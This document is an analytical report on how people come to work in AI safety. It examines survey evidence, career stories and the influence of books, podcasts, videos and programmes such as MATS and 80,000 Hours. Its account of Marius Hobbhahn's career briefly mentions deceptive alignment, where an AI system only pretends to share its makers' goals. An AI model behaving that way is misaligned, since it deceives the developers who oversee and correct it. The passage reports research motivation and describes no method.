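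Recruiters also tend to find people like themselves. Gledhill (2023), in *Why EA Community building*, credits EA groups with moving the right people towards the right opportunities, but concedes that they filter badly because they also select for people who like spending time with other effective altruists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a related problem in research, that people worried about existential risk from AI may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage by building their own intellectual world outside the universities. A field that recruits through friends will probably keep the blind spots those friends share.

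Advocates have two good replies. The first is that recruiters can choose different targets. Security experts and policymakers have little in common with the students who run university groups. Attendees of the 2024 forum strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism (EA). Gledhill expects groups devoted to AI safety to attract talented people whom the EA framing would put off. Bergal would like programmes for mid-career professionals and workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics.

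The second reply is that the field can advertise widely and select later. If a fellowship accepts applications from anyone and judges them on a piece of work, its organizers don't have to guess where able people live, and Dunja would have the same chance as a Harvard student. But they would have to read many weak applications. The commenter who named the three leaders thought the extra reading might be worthwhile if strict entry requirements would deter a few of the most talented people from applying.

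## What people in the field say drew them in

Answers from several hundred people are better evidence than any one career story, because both camps can find stories that support their view. No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety workers how they entered the field. The closest substitutes are the EA Survey and two surveys that a large funder ran of people it considered promising. In these surveys, many people first encountered the ideas through books, blogs and websites, but they gave organisations, groups and friends most of the credit for what they did next.

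### Who answered

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future. Many worked on AI risk or planned to, while others had chosen biosecurity or building the EA community. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers had come to look especially valuable since mid-2017. As a rough test, advisers should have preferred keeping the person in the field to a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation. Staff invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 replies to a questionnaire that took about three hours.

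In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) reports that 61% of these respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. For first degrees alone the share was 44%, about three times the figure in the 2019 EA Survey. Promising people may well cluster at such universities, but advisers could only recommend people they had come across, and anyone a well-connected adviser knows has usually met others in the field too. Dunja would have had no chance of being invited while she was listening to podcasts alone. The sample therefore probably overstates the importance of personal contact, and the high response rate doesn't correct this, because the bias comes from who was invited.

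Rose also warns that the answers are mostly success stories, because people whom a book or a student group put off altogether wouldn't be in the sample. Some respondents did report bad experiences, more often with organisations and writing linked to the rationalist community (people interested in clear thinking, many of whom gather on LessWrong) than with others.

The same funder ran a similar survey in 2023. According to Asya Bergal, the respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. One aim was to evaluate grants her team had made, so the funder was partly judging its own work when it chose the sample, wrote the questions and sorted the answers.

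The EA Survey is open to anyone who sees a link to it, so its samples are not hand-picked, and they are much larger. Moss's *EA Survey 2019* had 2,137 answers to the question of where people first heard of effective altruism, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had 1,912. But the question measures how people entered EA, which may differ from how they came to AI safety. Rethink Priorities has found that around 60% of longtermist respondents previously prioritised a different cause. The survey would record a book on global poverty for someone who joined because of it, even if they first took AI risk seriously years later, after arguing about it at a student group.

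Results for respondents who prioritise AI would be more useful here. The survey reports compare routes into EA by gender, ethnicity and level of engagement, but apparently not by preferred cause. The closest stand-in is the highly engaged group, who prioritise AI risk more than less engaged respondents do, according to Rethink Priorities' data.

### Where they first heard of the ideas

Open Philanthropy asked its 2020 respondents to describe in a paragraph or two how they came to their work, and how they first learned of EA or related ideas such as Nick Bostrom's writing on existential risk. Rose read each answer and tagged it with up to three sources of first exposure. About 15% of respondents got more than one tag, because they couldn't remember which source came first or had come across two independently at about the same time.

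The result depends heavily on how Rose classified cases in which a friend recommended something. If a friend casually mentioned a novel, and the respondent loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Rose used the personal-contact tag only when a friend, partner or relative was central to the story. Rose also counted every case in which such a person played any part, and found 79 out of 217, or 36%, about ten percentage points more than under the stricter tag. So roughly one respondent in ten was introduced by media that another person had pointed them to.

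The other 64% didn't all come through media. Some first heard of the ideas in a philosophy class or at an event run by a student group, neither of which Rose counted as personal contact.

Respondents first heard of the ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% were 18 or under. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age for them. The median year of first exposure was 2015, and Rose estimates that it then took two to four years for people to come to an adviser's notice. The survey therefore covers people who found the ideas well before ChatGPT and before most of today's AI risk videos.

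This delay probably explains the largest difference between the 2020 survey and the EA Survey of the same year. Only about 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents first heard through a podcast, compared with about 7% in the EA Survey. The EA Survey figure rose from 3% among respondents who joined before 2017 to 15.2% among those who joined in 2020, mostly because of one host, Sam Harris. A survey of established people can miss a new channel for years. One popular show can also make a type of media look more effective than it usually is, and by the 2024 round the share coming through podcasts had dropped among the newest members.

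In the EA Survey, respondents choose one answer from a list for how they first heard of EA, then tick every factor that was important in getting them involved. The table shows the main results.

| Share of respondents | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heard from a personal contact | 14% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| First heard through 80,000 Hours | 10% | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| First heard through a book, article or blog post | 11% | 9% | 13% | 13% |
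| Say 80,000 Hours was important | 47% | 50% | 58% | 59% |
| Say personal contact was important | 34% | 35% | 44% | 45% |

Personal contact is the largest single source in every round, but the list splits media into many small categories. In 2024 a further 8.4% named the blog Astral Codex Ten, which was listed separately. When it is grouped with books, articles and other blogs, more people first heard of EA by reading about it than from someone they knew, even without counting 80,000 Hours or podcasts.

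Over the longer term, the share of respondents introduced by LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to under 10% in recent rounds, while 80,000 Hours' share rose from between 3% and 5% to 16%. A source's share can fall without it recruiting fewer people. When someone asked in the discussion under Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* whether older sites had become worse at recruiting, the reply was that GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose share had fallen, still brought in similar numbers of respondents each year. Comparisons between people who joined at different times can also mislead, because some sources may bring in people who leave sooner and so don't appear in later surveys.

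In the 2024 survey, only about 2% of men and 0.4% of women had first heard of EA through a video other than a TED talk. The survey was open in December 2024, seven months before the *AI 2027* film came out.

The routes also differ between groups. In 2024 about 25% of women first heard about EA from a personal contact, compared with 15% of men, while men were nearly twice as likely to name a podcast. Among respondents who weren't white, 22% named 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of white respondents, but they were less likely to name a podcast. This gives some support to the claim that published material reaches people whom personal networks miss, but it depends on the material, since podcasts seem to have brought in more people like those already in EA.

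Rethink Priorities also tried to measure how much first exposure was due to deliberate effort. For the 2024 round, its staff classified 1,196 written answers:

- 31.2% involved active outreach, such as an advertisement, an EA group, or a talk or podcast by a prominent member of the movement.
- 24% involved passive outreach, as when someone searched for advice on ethical careers and found a website made by effective altruists.
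- 44.8% involved neither, as when someone heard from a friend or read about EA in an ordinary newspaper.

Some form of outreach was therefore involved in 55.2% of cases. This figure can't settle arguments about the role of media, because podcast interviews and student group stalls both count as active outreach. The line between active and passive is also blurred, since a person who happens upon a book may have found it because of a publicist's work. The figure does show that a large share of people arrived without anyone in the movement having tried to reach them, even indirectly.

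### What they credit with their careers

How people first hear of a field can differ widely from what gets them involved in it. In the 2019 EA Survey, only 0.2% of respondents first heard of EA at an EA Global conference, but about 10% said the conferences were important in getting them involved. For local groups, the figures were 5.2% and 23.5%. Few people would go to a conference on a subject they had never heard of, so counting first exposures understates the influence of conferences.

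In its 2020 survey Open Philanthropy asked about 34 organisations, works, groups and discussion forums, and had respondents judge how much each had increased the good they expected to do in the world. Rose divides the credit as follows:

| Type of influence | Share of credit among the 34 listed items | Share when specific people are added |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Books, blog posts and other content | 20–30% | 15% |
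| Groups and discussion forums | 10–20% | 10% |
| Conversations and other contact with specific people | Not included | 30% |

The second column comes from a single question about the few largest influences on each person, and its figures are rough. Respondents gave contact with specific people about twice as much credit as content, which fits the claim that people tend to change career after talking to someone. By this measure, some individuals had as much effect as entire organisations or the collected works of well-known authors.

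Before the survey, Rose and a colleague had thought it plausible that a few efforts to build the community had more than a hundred times as much effect as the rest. The survey's credit was spread much more evenly, although large differences remained. Groups were an exception, with those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard receiving between 40% and 55% of all credit given to groups. This may be partly because the advisers knew many people from these universities, but some other leading universities got very little credit, which Rose took as a sign that groups there might have room to do more.

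In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to name their top four influences without giving them a list. This has an advantage over the EA Survey's tick-boxes, because people can't choose an organisation merely because it is listed. University groups came first, named by 25% of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%). 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

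The 60% figure is some evidence that capacity-building works, but it also depends on how much of the field her team funds. A funder that supported nearly every student group and conference would get a high figure even if each had only a modest effect. The figure also doesn't measure the programmes' counterfactual effect.

Bergal published counts for the most common answers. Individual authors and one blog received a total of 106 mentions, compared with 82 for university groups. Because a respondent could name several authors, the number of people who credited writing is somewhere between 37, the count for the most-mentioned author, and 106, or 11% to 32% of the sample.

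The published counts have no row for friends, partners or relatives, although Bergal gives "my partner" as an example of an answer. They therefore can't be used to compare media with personal relationships. They also understate the influence of new programmes. MATS got 2% in 2023, when it was about two years old and few of its graduates could have been far into their careers.

The EA Survey shows a similar difference between highly engaged respondents and the rest. In 2024 the two groups ticked these factors as important:

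| Factor | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 61% | 27% | 2.3 |
| An EA group | 41% | 19% | 2.1 |
| A book | 36% | 18% | 2.0 |
| A podcast | 23% | 17% | 1.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 62% | 56% | 1.1 |

Highly engaged people tend to tick more boxes, so the ratios are more informative than the percentages. Personal contact has the highest ratio, and the ratio for books is almost as high as for groups. The ratio for podcasts is lower, perhaps partly because they brought in many people recently, and newer members tend to be less engaged.

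A reader of the 2022 results suspected that the comparison was circular. The survey gives going to an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement, so people who go to conferences may rate themselves as engaged for that reason. According to a reply in the discussion under Sleegers and Moss, about 45% of highly engaged respondents had never been to one, and personal contact also shows a large difference even though the scale doesn't mention it. Many more respondents have read a book on EA than have attended a local group, according to the same reply, but more say a group was important than say a book was. A group therefore seems to matter more to each person it reaches. This could be because meeting people is persuasive, or because those who attend were already keen.

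### Is 80,000 Hours a publisher or an adviser?

80,000 Hours is near the top of every list, but it's hard to say what that means for AI risk media. Respondents who name it may mean its website or podcast, which are media, or a call with an adviser, which is close to targeted recruitment. A survey would record Neel Nanda's call, for instance, only as "80,000 Hours".

Surveys differ in how they classify 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy used the 80,000 Hours tag only for the website when it coded first exposures, so there it counts as media. In the division of credit above, 80,000 Hours presumably counts as an organisation, which would exclude the influence of its articles from the share for content. The EA Survey has separate boxes for 80,000 Hours and for podcasts, so someone who first heard of EA on the 80,000 Hours podcast could reasonably tick either. Moss found few mentions of that podcast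 under either heading in 2019 and suggests it may do more for people who already know about EA than for newcomers.

The choice can reverse the ranking in the 2023 survey. The table groups Bergal's published counts by type, leaving out research institutes, funders and an entry labelled "broad group".

| Type of influence | Mentions in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Writing by individual authors | 106 |
| LessWrong and the EA Forum | 23 |
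| University groups | 82 |
| EA conferences | 38 |
| Camps, courses, fellowships and workshops | 38 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |

Whether media or groups and programmes received more mentions in this survey depends on how one classifies 80,000 Hours. Without it, groups and programmes lead by 158 mentions to 129. Counting it as media puts media ahead by 195 to 158, while counting it as a programme extends the lead of groups and programmes to 224 to 129.

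Comments in the EA Survey suggest that most respondents who ticked 80,000 Hours first came across the organisation through its website. In 2019, 92 of these respondents added details. Of these, 23% had searched for something like careers that do the most good, 17% had heard of it from a personal contact, and 8% mentioned a local group. In 2022, independent search was again the most common route, and far fewer people mentioned advertisements. Someone who searches for such careers is already looking for a new direction, unlike someone watching a film that YouTube suggested.

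80,000 Hours also promotes the EA Survey to its own audience, which raises the share of respondents who credit it. It sent 25% of respondents in 2020 and 18.5% in 2024. When Rethink Priorities removed the people it had sent in 2024, the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called it important fell from 59% to 53%. This overcorrects, since people who owe their involvement to 80,000 Hours are more likely to see the survey link in its newsletter. The true shares are probably in between, and even at 53% it ranks first among the factors people call important.

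Other labels are imprecise in the same way. Of 58 people who ticked LessWrong in 2019 and gave details, 14% mentioned an in-person event and 14% a local group, although LessWrong is a website. Some who ticked personal contact had been given a book.

### Surveys of AI safety workers

Surveys aimed at AI safety itself have mostly not asked what drew people to the field. AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helped newcomers, ran one in early 2021. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers its questions about what information people lacked, what would help them and why they weren't working on AI safety. AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* covers another question, which asked people for a wish list. None of these questions was about how people came to the subject.

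One of the organisers estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. This estimate is about where people found the survey, which may not be where they first heard of AI risk. Many of the respondents were also interested in the field but not yet working in it. Still, the estimate suggests that by 2021 Miles could reach about as many people willing to fill in a form about AI safety careers as all the other places where the organisers had posted it.

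Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop had a better sample for this purpose in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. Respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many smaller organisations, and 18% said they were helping to lead one. The questions covered demographics, personality, moral values and opinions about the field, but the description of the survey mentions no question about what drew people in. Answers to such a question would have favoured LessWrong, because the team found nearly all its respondents there.

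Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* describes the paths individual researchers took, based on interviews with them. Its author warns that the interviewees aren't a random sample and that people who tried and failed to enter the field are missing.

At least two attempts have come closer. *Seeking Survey Responses Attitudes Towards AI Risks* invited people in the EA and rationalist communities, including those who didn't work on AI safety, to take a revised version of a survey that had asked how respondents first came across the topic. A commenter on the analysis of AI safety surveys mentions an in-depth survey of 70 people about which arguments had persuaded them, and offers to share anonymised results privately. Seventy responses would be a small sample, but possibly the only one about AI risk in particular.

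No survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have filled the gap. The funder's latest figures are from 2023, and the EA Survey's are from the end of 2024. Anyone the *AI 2027* film brought into the field joined too recently to appear in either.

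## The record of particular books, blogs, podcasts and videos

Among individual authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky has the strongest record in surveys of people who work on catastrophic risks. He founded LessWrong and has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. When Coefficient Giving asked 329 people in 2023 for their top four career influences, 37 named his writing, more than twice as many as named any other author's. Asya Bergal published counts for each author rather than each work, so the works in the table are only examples of what respondents may have read.

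| Author | Mentions (of 329 people) | A well-known work | Subject of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 37 | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Clear thinking |
| Will MacAskill | 17 | *Doing Good Better* | Charity and careers |
| Peter Singer | 14 | *The Life You Can Save* | Global poverty |
| Nick Bostrom | 12 | *Superintelligence* | AI |
| Toby Ord | 12 | *The Precipice* | Threats to humanity's survival, including AI |
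| Scott Alexander | 9 | The blog Astral Codex Ten | Many subjects |

The order below Yudkowsky means little. Even if the 329 people had been a random sample of the field, 12 mentions would be consistent with a true share of about 2% to 6%, and MacAskill's 17 mentions with a share of about 3% to 8%. Another 12 respondents named LessWrong, and some of them may have been thinking of Yudkowsky's essays there.

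The funder's 2020 survey listed 34 influences. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* also puts the works of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer among the seven with the most impact on respondents, across several measures. Some authors' writing had at least as much impact as whole organisations. Rose chose not to publish a ranking of the items, and thinks most of the influence dates from 2015 to 2018.

### Books that are not about AI

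In the 2024 EA Survey, 220 respondents gave details of the book, article or blog post through which they first heard of effective altruism. About 35% named Singer, 19% MacAskill and under 4% Yudkowsky, nearly the reverse of the funder's list. The difference is partly due to the questionnaires, because the EA Survey question is about first exposure and LessWrong has a separate box, which many of Yudkowsky's readers would tick. The EA Survey is also a poor guide to which authors matter for AI safety, because many respondents joined effective altruism because of other causes.

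A book about charity can lead to AI safety work if the reader comes across the subject later. Catherine Brewer, the grantmaker who found 80,000 Hours by searching online, later read *Doing Good Better* and joined the EA group at Oxford. According to the summary in Bergal's essay, Brewer made friends there who were interested in AI safety, and became interested by arguing with them. One of them told Brewer to apply for a summer fellowship. Scott Emmons took an ethics course in his first year at university and read Singer's *Practical Ethics*, which interested him in utilitarianism. He came to AI safety through *Superintelligence* and articles by 80,000 Hours, and was doing a doctorate at Berkeley when Nonlinear interviewed him.

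*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan novel that led Neel Nanda to LessWrong at 14, is a similar case. It makes no extended argument about AI, so it is AI risk media only in a loose sense, but readers who like it often move on to LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk constantly. In the 2019 EA Survey, only 58 people who had first heard of EA through LessWrong left comments, and Moss found that 24% of them, or about 14 people, mentioned the novel. In 2024, five respondents named it as the book that had introduced them to EA, though others may again have ticked LessWrong instead.

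Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey were somewhat more likely than those in that year's EA Survey to name the novel or LessWrong as their first exposure. This fits the funder's later count for Yudkowsky, but first exposure to the novel doesn't show that it persuaded anyone to change career.

Wait But Why, a blog of long illustrated essays for a general audience, did better than Rose had expected. About half as many of Open Philanthropy's respondents first encountered the ideas through the blog as through Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Respondents credited two essays. One, about superintelligent AI, draws on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, so some of the credit belongs to them. The other, about choosing a career, links to 80,000 Hours. Readers who followed the link might well tell a later survey that they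 had come through 80,000 Hours, and in 2019 five people who gave that answer mentioned the blog in their comments.

Ondrej Bajgar read the essay on AI while studying mathematics. He told Nonlinear that it convinced him of AI's "radical importance", and he began teaching himself machine learning, though not safety. He took a job at IBM Watson, where he worked on systems that process text. His concern about safety came from the large AI conferences he attended for work, where he gradually became worried that the field was moving fast and that researchers were giving little thought to the long-term effects. He then joined a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and two years later began a doctorate.

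### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book appears to have influenced people who already knew something about the subject more often than it introduced newcomers to it. Rose's 2020 list of the most influential items includes Bostrom's works, but fewer of the people surveyed first heard of the ideas through Bostrom than through a class at school or university, and classes accounted for only about 4%.

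Nonlinear's interviews with eleven safety researchers gave similar results. Three said the book had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same about writing by 80,000 Hours. Alex Turner read Yudkowsky's novel at college in 2016 and *Superintelligence* in 2017, when he was already doing a doctorate in AI. Bostrom's book convinced him that AI safety was a big problem and led him to look into whether he was suited to working on it. He studied mathematics from a safety institute's reading guide, sought out researchers in the field, and won an internship at a Berkeley centre for AI safety in 2018. He then changed the subject of his doctorate, which meant changing supervisor.

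Another interviewee moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading the book. The third, Emmons, had already decided on an academic career. All three were studying science or mathematics at university when the book redirected them, and none went straight from reading it to a job.

Eleven researchers are too few to give a meaningful percentage. Nonlinear notes that *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on AI risk when these people were becoming interested. They had few alternatives, so its record doesn't show that it was more persuasive than other books would have been. Nonlinear thinks it may no longer be the best book to recommend, and mentions *The Alignment Problem* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* as newer options.

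### Two careers that began with reading

Marius Hobbhahn received *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, but he didn't start doing AI safety research until 2022. Bergal had Claude, an AI model, summarise Hobbhahn's account of the years between, and lightly edited the result. Hobbhahn studied cognitive science and took a bachelor's degree in computer science alongside it. To prepare for safety work, he then did a master's degree in machine learning and started a doctorate.

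If the summary describes Hobbhahn's motives correctly, the book, or something soon after it, changed his plans years before that change led to any research. A 2018 follow-up of the book's readers would have recorded him as a student with no AI safety job.

His first safety research was a side project, paid for by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on catastrophic risks. In early 2023 he paused his doctorate to join MATS. He came to think that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its makers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He started Apollo Research in response. Bostrom's book may have given him the general aim, but the grant let him start, and he settled on the specific gap around the time he was at MATS. Somebody also gave him the book, but Rose's rule for the 2020 survey would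 probably credit the book and leave that person out.

Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, took even longer to act on his reading. According to Bergal's summary, he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and LessWrong in high school but didn't expect very capable AI to arrive soon. He came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020, while doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, where he helped run the EA group. He had been a climate activist and then grown interested in modelling nuclear winter. Reading *The Precipice* moved his attention to AI.

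He came across Ord's book when he was already looking for the most serious risk he could work on and had people around him asking the same question. He completed the first round of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Two research organisations rejected him before he got a place in the MATS pilot. He also went to a workshop in Berkeley, where he met Buck Shlegeris, several other established figures and many future colleagues. Towards the end of his MATS fellowship, he wrote a document on how to improve the programme and sent it to one of the organisers, who invited him to join the team. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

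There is more reason to credit this career to *The Precipice* than to the novel, even though the novel came first, because his interests changed after he read *The Precipice*. But reading it didn't get him a job, and after the two rejections he might have gone back to physics if MATS hadn't taken him. The same book is part of Gabriel Wu's story. He was given a copy when he arrived at Harvard, and Hobbhahn's book was also a gift. 80,000 Hours gave away nearly 123,000 books between 2022 and 2024, according to its review, but that figure doesn't show how many people read them.

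### Sam Harris and the 80,000 Hours Podcast

One show, Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, dominates the evidence on podcasts. In the 2020 EA Survey, about 7% of respondents had first heard of EA through a podcast, and about 60% of those named Harris, so he accounts for roughly 4% of the sample. Rethink Priorities found a similar share, 59%, among podcast listeners who had joined in 2020. The share was also 59% in 2019, then 63% in 2022 and 51% in 2024. Other hosts were far behind, and the runner-up in 2024, Tim Ferriss, had 9%.

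Much of this effect came through one guest, MacAskill. In 2019 his name appeared in 63% of the podcast comments that Moss analysed, slightly more often than Harris's. Harris interviewed him again in 2020 and publicly took the Giving What We Can pledge. People who joined after that interview may have done so because they wanted to give money, and the survey doesn't show how many of them later turned to AI. Harris's share is good evidence that a popular host can bring many people to a movement, but very weak evidence about AI safety careers.

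In surveys, few people have named the 80,000 Hours Podcast as their introduction to EA, but many have credited it with helping them have a positive impact. In 2019, about one of the 115 people who gave details of the podcast that introduced them to EA named it. In 2020, Rethink Priorities asked EA Survey respondents what had most increased their ability to have a positive impact, and allowed several answers. The podcast got 20.6%, compared with 21.5% for all EA books together, 25.6% for EA groups and 37.1% for the 80,000 Hours website.

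The two results are compatible if the podcast mostly reaches people who already know the ideas, as Moss suspected. The format would explain this, since a newcomer is unlikely to start with a long interview about a specialist's research. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its users, 61% had heard of EA before they came across the organisation. That survey is also weak evidence, because its respondents were probably more devoted than the typical listener. 80,000 Hours advertised it twice on the podcast and three times in its newsletter, and sent personal messages to people it had helped.

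The 20.6% figure is also hard to interpret, because "positive impact" could mean a better choice of charity. The audience has changed since the survey too, so today's listeners could answer very differently. According to 80,000 Hours, listening time nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, and YouTube's share of it rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. 80,000 Hours suspects that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its audience elsewhere.

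Michaël Trazzi says that over the years he has met quite a few people, at MATS and at safety organisations, who told him they discovered AI safety through his podcast, *The Inside View*. He gives no number, and people who enjoyed a podcast are more likely than others to introduce themselves to its host.

### Rob Miles's videos

Rob Miles has been making videos about AI safety for longer than almost anyone else on YouTube. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, in varying words, who their favourite AI safety creator was and which AI safety YouTubers they watched or had watched. He reports that everyone named Miles first, which surprised him because Miles's view counts are not especially high. The next most common answers were the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* and AI in Context, whose film about *AI 2027* had come out two months earlier.

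Abramovitch carried out the poll over three days and didn't try to select a sample. He approached anyone who seemed friendly at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday, and messaged a few acquaintances. Only four of the roughly 50 respondents were people he had contacted because he knew they worked in AI safety. He accepts that the results lean towards San Francisco and towards people interested in the subject. A larger problem is that neither question was about careers. The replies show that Miles is well known in one social circle, but not whether his videos led anyone to consider changing jobs.

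Trazzi objected that the wording favoured Miles, who for about eight years had been practically the only person talking to a camera about AI safety. He also questioned what Abramovitch inferred from the answers. Abramovitch had rated Miles's audience at 12 for quality, compared with 4 for the audience of Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated films. Even if most good researchers watch Miles, it doesn't follow that most of his viewers would make good researchers. Abramovitch's second reason for the rating was that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, a computer science channel popular with young people who enjoy technical problems. This is a better argument than the one based on the poll, but it suggests only that these viewers might be able to do the work and doesn't show whether they went on to do it.

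Abramovitch also says three people told him they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is his most direct evidence about careers, but it consists only of three people's own views of why they chose this work.

The other figure for Miles is the organiser's guess that his audience supplied half the responses to AI Safety Support's 2021 survey. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that at least 120 people answered one of the survey's questions, so half would be at least 60 people. The guess is based on timing, so it would include anyone who found the link elsewhere on the same day as his viewers. It is still more relevant to careers than the poll, because everyone counted had answered questions about working in AI safety, but it doesn't show how many later found such work.

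### Works from 2025 and 2026

Two of the most prominent recent works, the *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025) and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), came out too late for the surveys.

80,000 Hours reports that the film about the scenario has had 5.1 million views, nearly two million of them in its first week. By the time of the review, AI in Context had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the organisation's main channel. These figures show how many people the film reached and that some of them wanted to see more, but not how many went on to careers in AI safety. 80,000 Hours had not yet decided which measures to use for its video work.

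80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who took up opportunities in 2024 that they had found on its job board, and it expects the true number to be up to three times as high. A job board is much easier to evaluate this way than a film, because its users are already looking for work and can say where they saw the vacancy. Someone who watched a film in 2025 and takes a job in 2028 may not think to mention the film.

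Rational Animations has more views than any other channel in Abramovitch's ranking, but it wasn't among the three names he heard most. This may be because Miles and Aric Floyd appear on screen, unlike the makers of Rational Animations, and people recall a presenter more easily than a studio. If so, surveys that ask people to name their influences from memory will undercount animated films, and a low count would be poor evidence that the films don't affect careers.

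The book that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026 has a longer history than the other recent works because it is a new edition of a career guide that has been free online for years. Among people who found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 and later made a career change that it counted, over a quarter named the guide as an influence. 80,000 Hours also found that the more impressive changes were more likely to involve the guide. Not all of these changes were towards AI safety, and the organisation was judging its own success.

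A second edition of the guide came out in 2023. 80,000 Hours reports that new newsletter subscriptions were 212% higher in the month after the release than in the month before, and that time spent on its website rose by about 30% over the first six months. 80,000 Hours also advertised heavily that year, which may account for some of the growth. Readers of the 2026 book may also differ from readers of the free guide, because many people found the website by searching for career advice, while a bookshop customer may have been looking for something else.

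## Whether they would have come anyway

Both sides can accept every figure from these surveys and still disagree about what to fund, because each can claim that the other's recruits would have come anyway. Someone who runs workshops can argue that anybody willing to read a long book about superintelligent machines was already heading for the field. A filmmaker can answer that a Harvard student whose friends work on AI safety has half a dozen ways into the field, while Dunja had only the film.

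The claim matters a great deal to the result. If a share p of AI safety workers credit a work, and a share q of those people would have entered the field without it, the work accounts for p(1 − q) of all workers. Take Yudkowsky's writing, which 11% of Coefficient Giving's respondents named in 2023, and suppose the same share held for the whole field:

| Share who would have entered anyway (q) | Share of workers the writing accounts for |
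|---|---|
| 20% | 11% × 0.8 = 8.8% |
| 80% | 11% × 0.2 = 2.2% |

In a field of 2,000 people, that is the difference between 176 recruits and 44. Surveys provide a rough estimate of p but little information about q.

The formula leaves out people who were influenced by a book but have forgotten it. It also ignores timing. Suppose q is 80%, and everyone who would have come anyway would have come two years later. Over 40-year careers, their earlier starts add 8.8% × 2/40, or about 0.4% of the field's working time, to the 2.2%. If AI systems will outdo human researchers in five years, the earlier starts add 8.8% × 2/5, or 3.5%. So people who expect AI to advance quickly have reason to value a book that mostly brings people into the field sooner, even if it brings in few who would never have come otherwise.

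### Asking only those who entered

In a hypothetical group of 200 mathematics students, half read *Superintelligence*. Ten of the readers go into AI safety, and so do ten of the others. If the two halves were otherwise alike, the book made no difference to how many entered. But an interviewer who talks only to the twenty researchers will find that half of them read it, and several may sincerely say that it led them into the field. To find out that the book made no difference, the interviewer would also need to know how many of the other 180 students read it.

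A writer looked for people who had worked in machine learning before they came to AI safety, and asked them what had convinced them. The writer searched the Slack group of an introductory AI safety course and got answers from three people who met these criteria, all of whom named *Superintelligence*. A reader of the published account pointed out that they had also replied and hadn't mentioned the book. The writer explained that this reader didn't meet the criteria because they had become interested in safety before machine learning.

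That was a fair reason to exclude the reader, but it left a sample of three. Even if only 40% of such people credited the book, three in a row would do so about one time in 16. The reader also said they had read the book and generally liked it. The writer replied that this might have made the count four out of four, unless the book hadn't influenced the reader. It is easy to mistake liking a book for having been convinced by it. Everyone in the Slack group had already joined a course on AI safety, so the search could not have found someone who read Bostrom and took no interest in the subject.

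Many people believe the arguments about AI risk and carry on as before. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety* is a page on a personal wiki about what separates them from those who drop everything to work on the problem. Its author made that change sometime between 2016 and 2019 and still can't name the cause. If both groups have read the same books, the books don't explain the difference between them.

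People at an earlier stage also give different answers from established members. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (Harris, 2023) covers 63 British teenagers who had heard of effective altruism and joined programmes run by Harris's organisation, Leaf. The most common sources were Leaf itself, another programme called Non-Trivial, and school, none of which is as prominent in the EA Survey. Leaf's high ranking is expected, since all the respondents had joined its programmes. School is less prominent in the EA Survey either because people who hear of the ideas there seldom become active members, or because they later forget the lesson and name a book instead.

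### What people remember

People can forget within a few months how they heard of a course. BlueDot Impact asks applicants to its courses where they heard of them, and many write only "LinkedIn", which could mean a paid advertisement, a friend's post or a message. BlueDot asked 125 of these applicants to be more specific (Jones, 2024, *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*). Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen a post, 15 had seen an advertisement, and six had come by some other route on the site. Four couldn't remember, although all had applied within the previous three months.

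Jones concludes that at least 32% of these applications (15 of the 47 people who remembered) came from BlueDot's advertising. "At least" is too strong, because the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, depending on what the other 78 would have answered. Jones also had to count posts from BlueDot's own accounts as advertisements, because applicants might not know the difference. Recall is probably a bigger problem in career surveys, which ask people to weigh events from five or ten years ago rather than a recent click.

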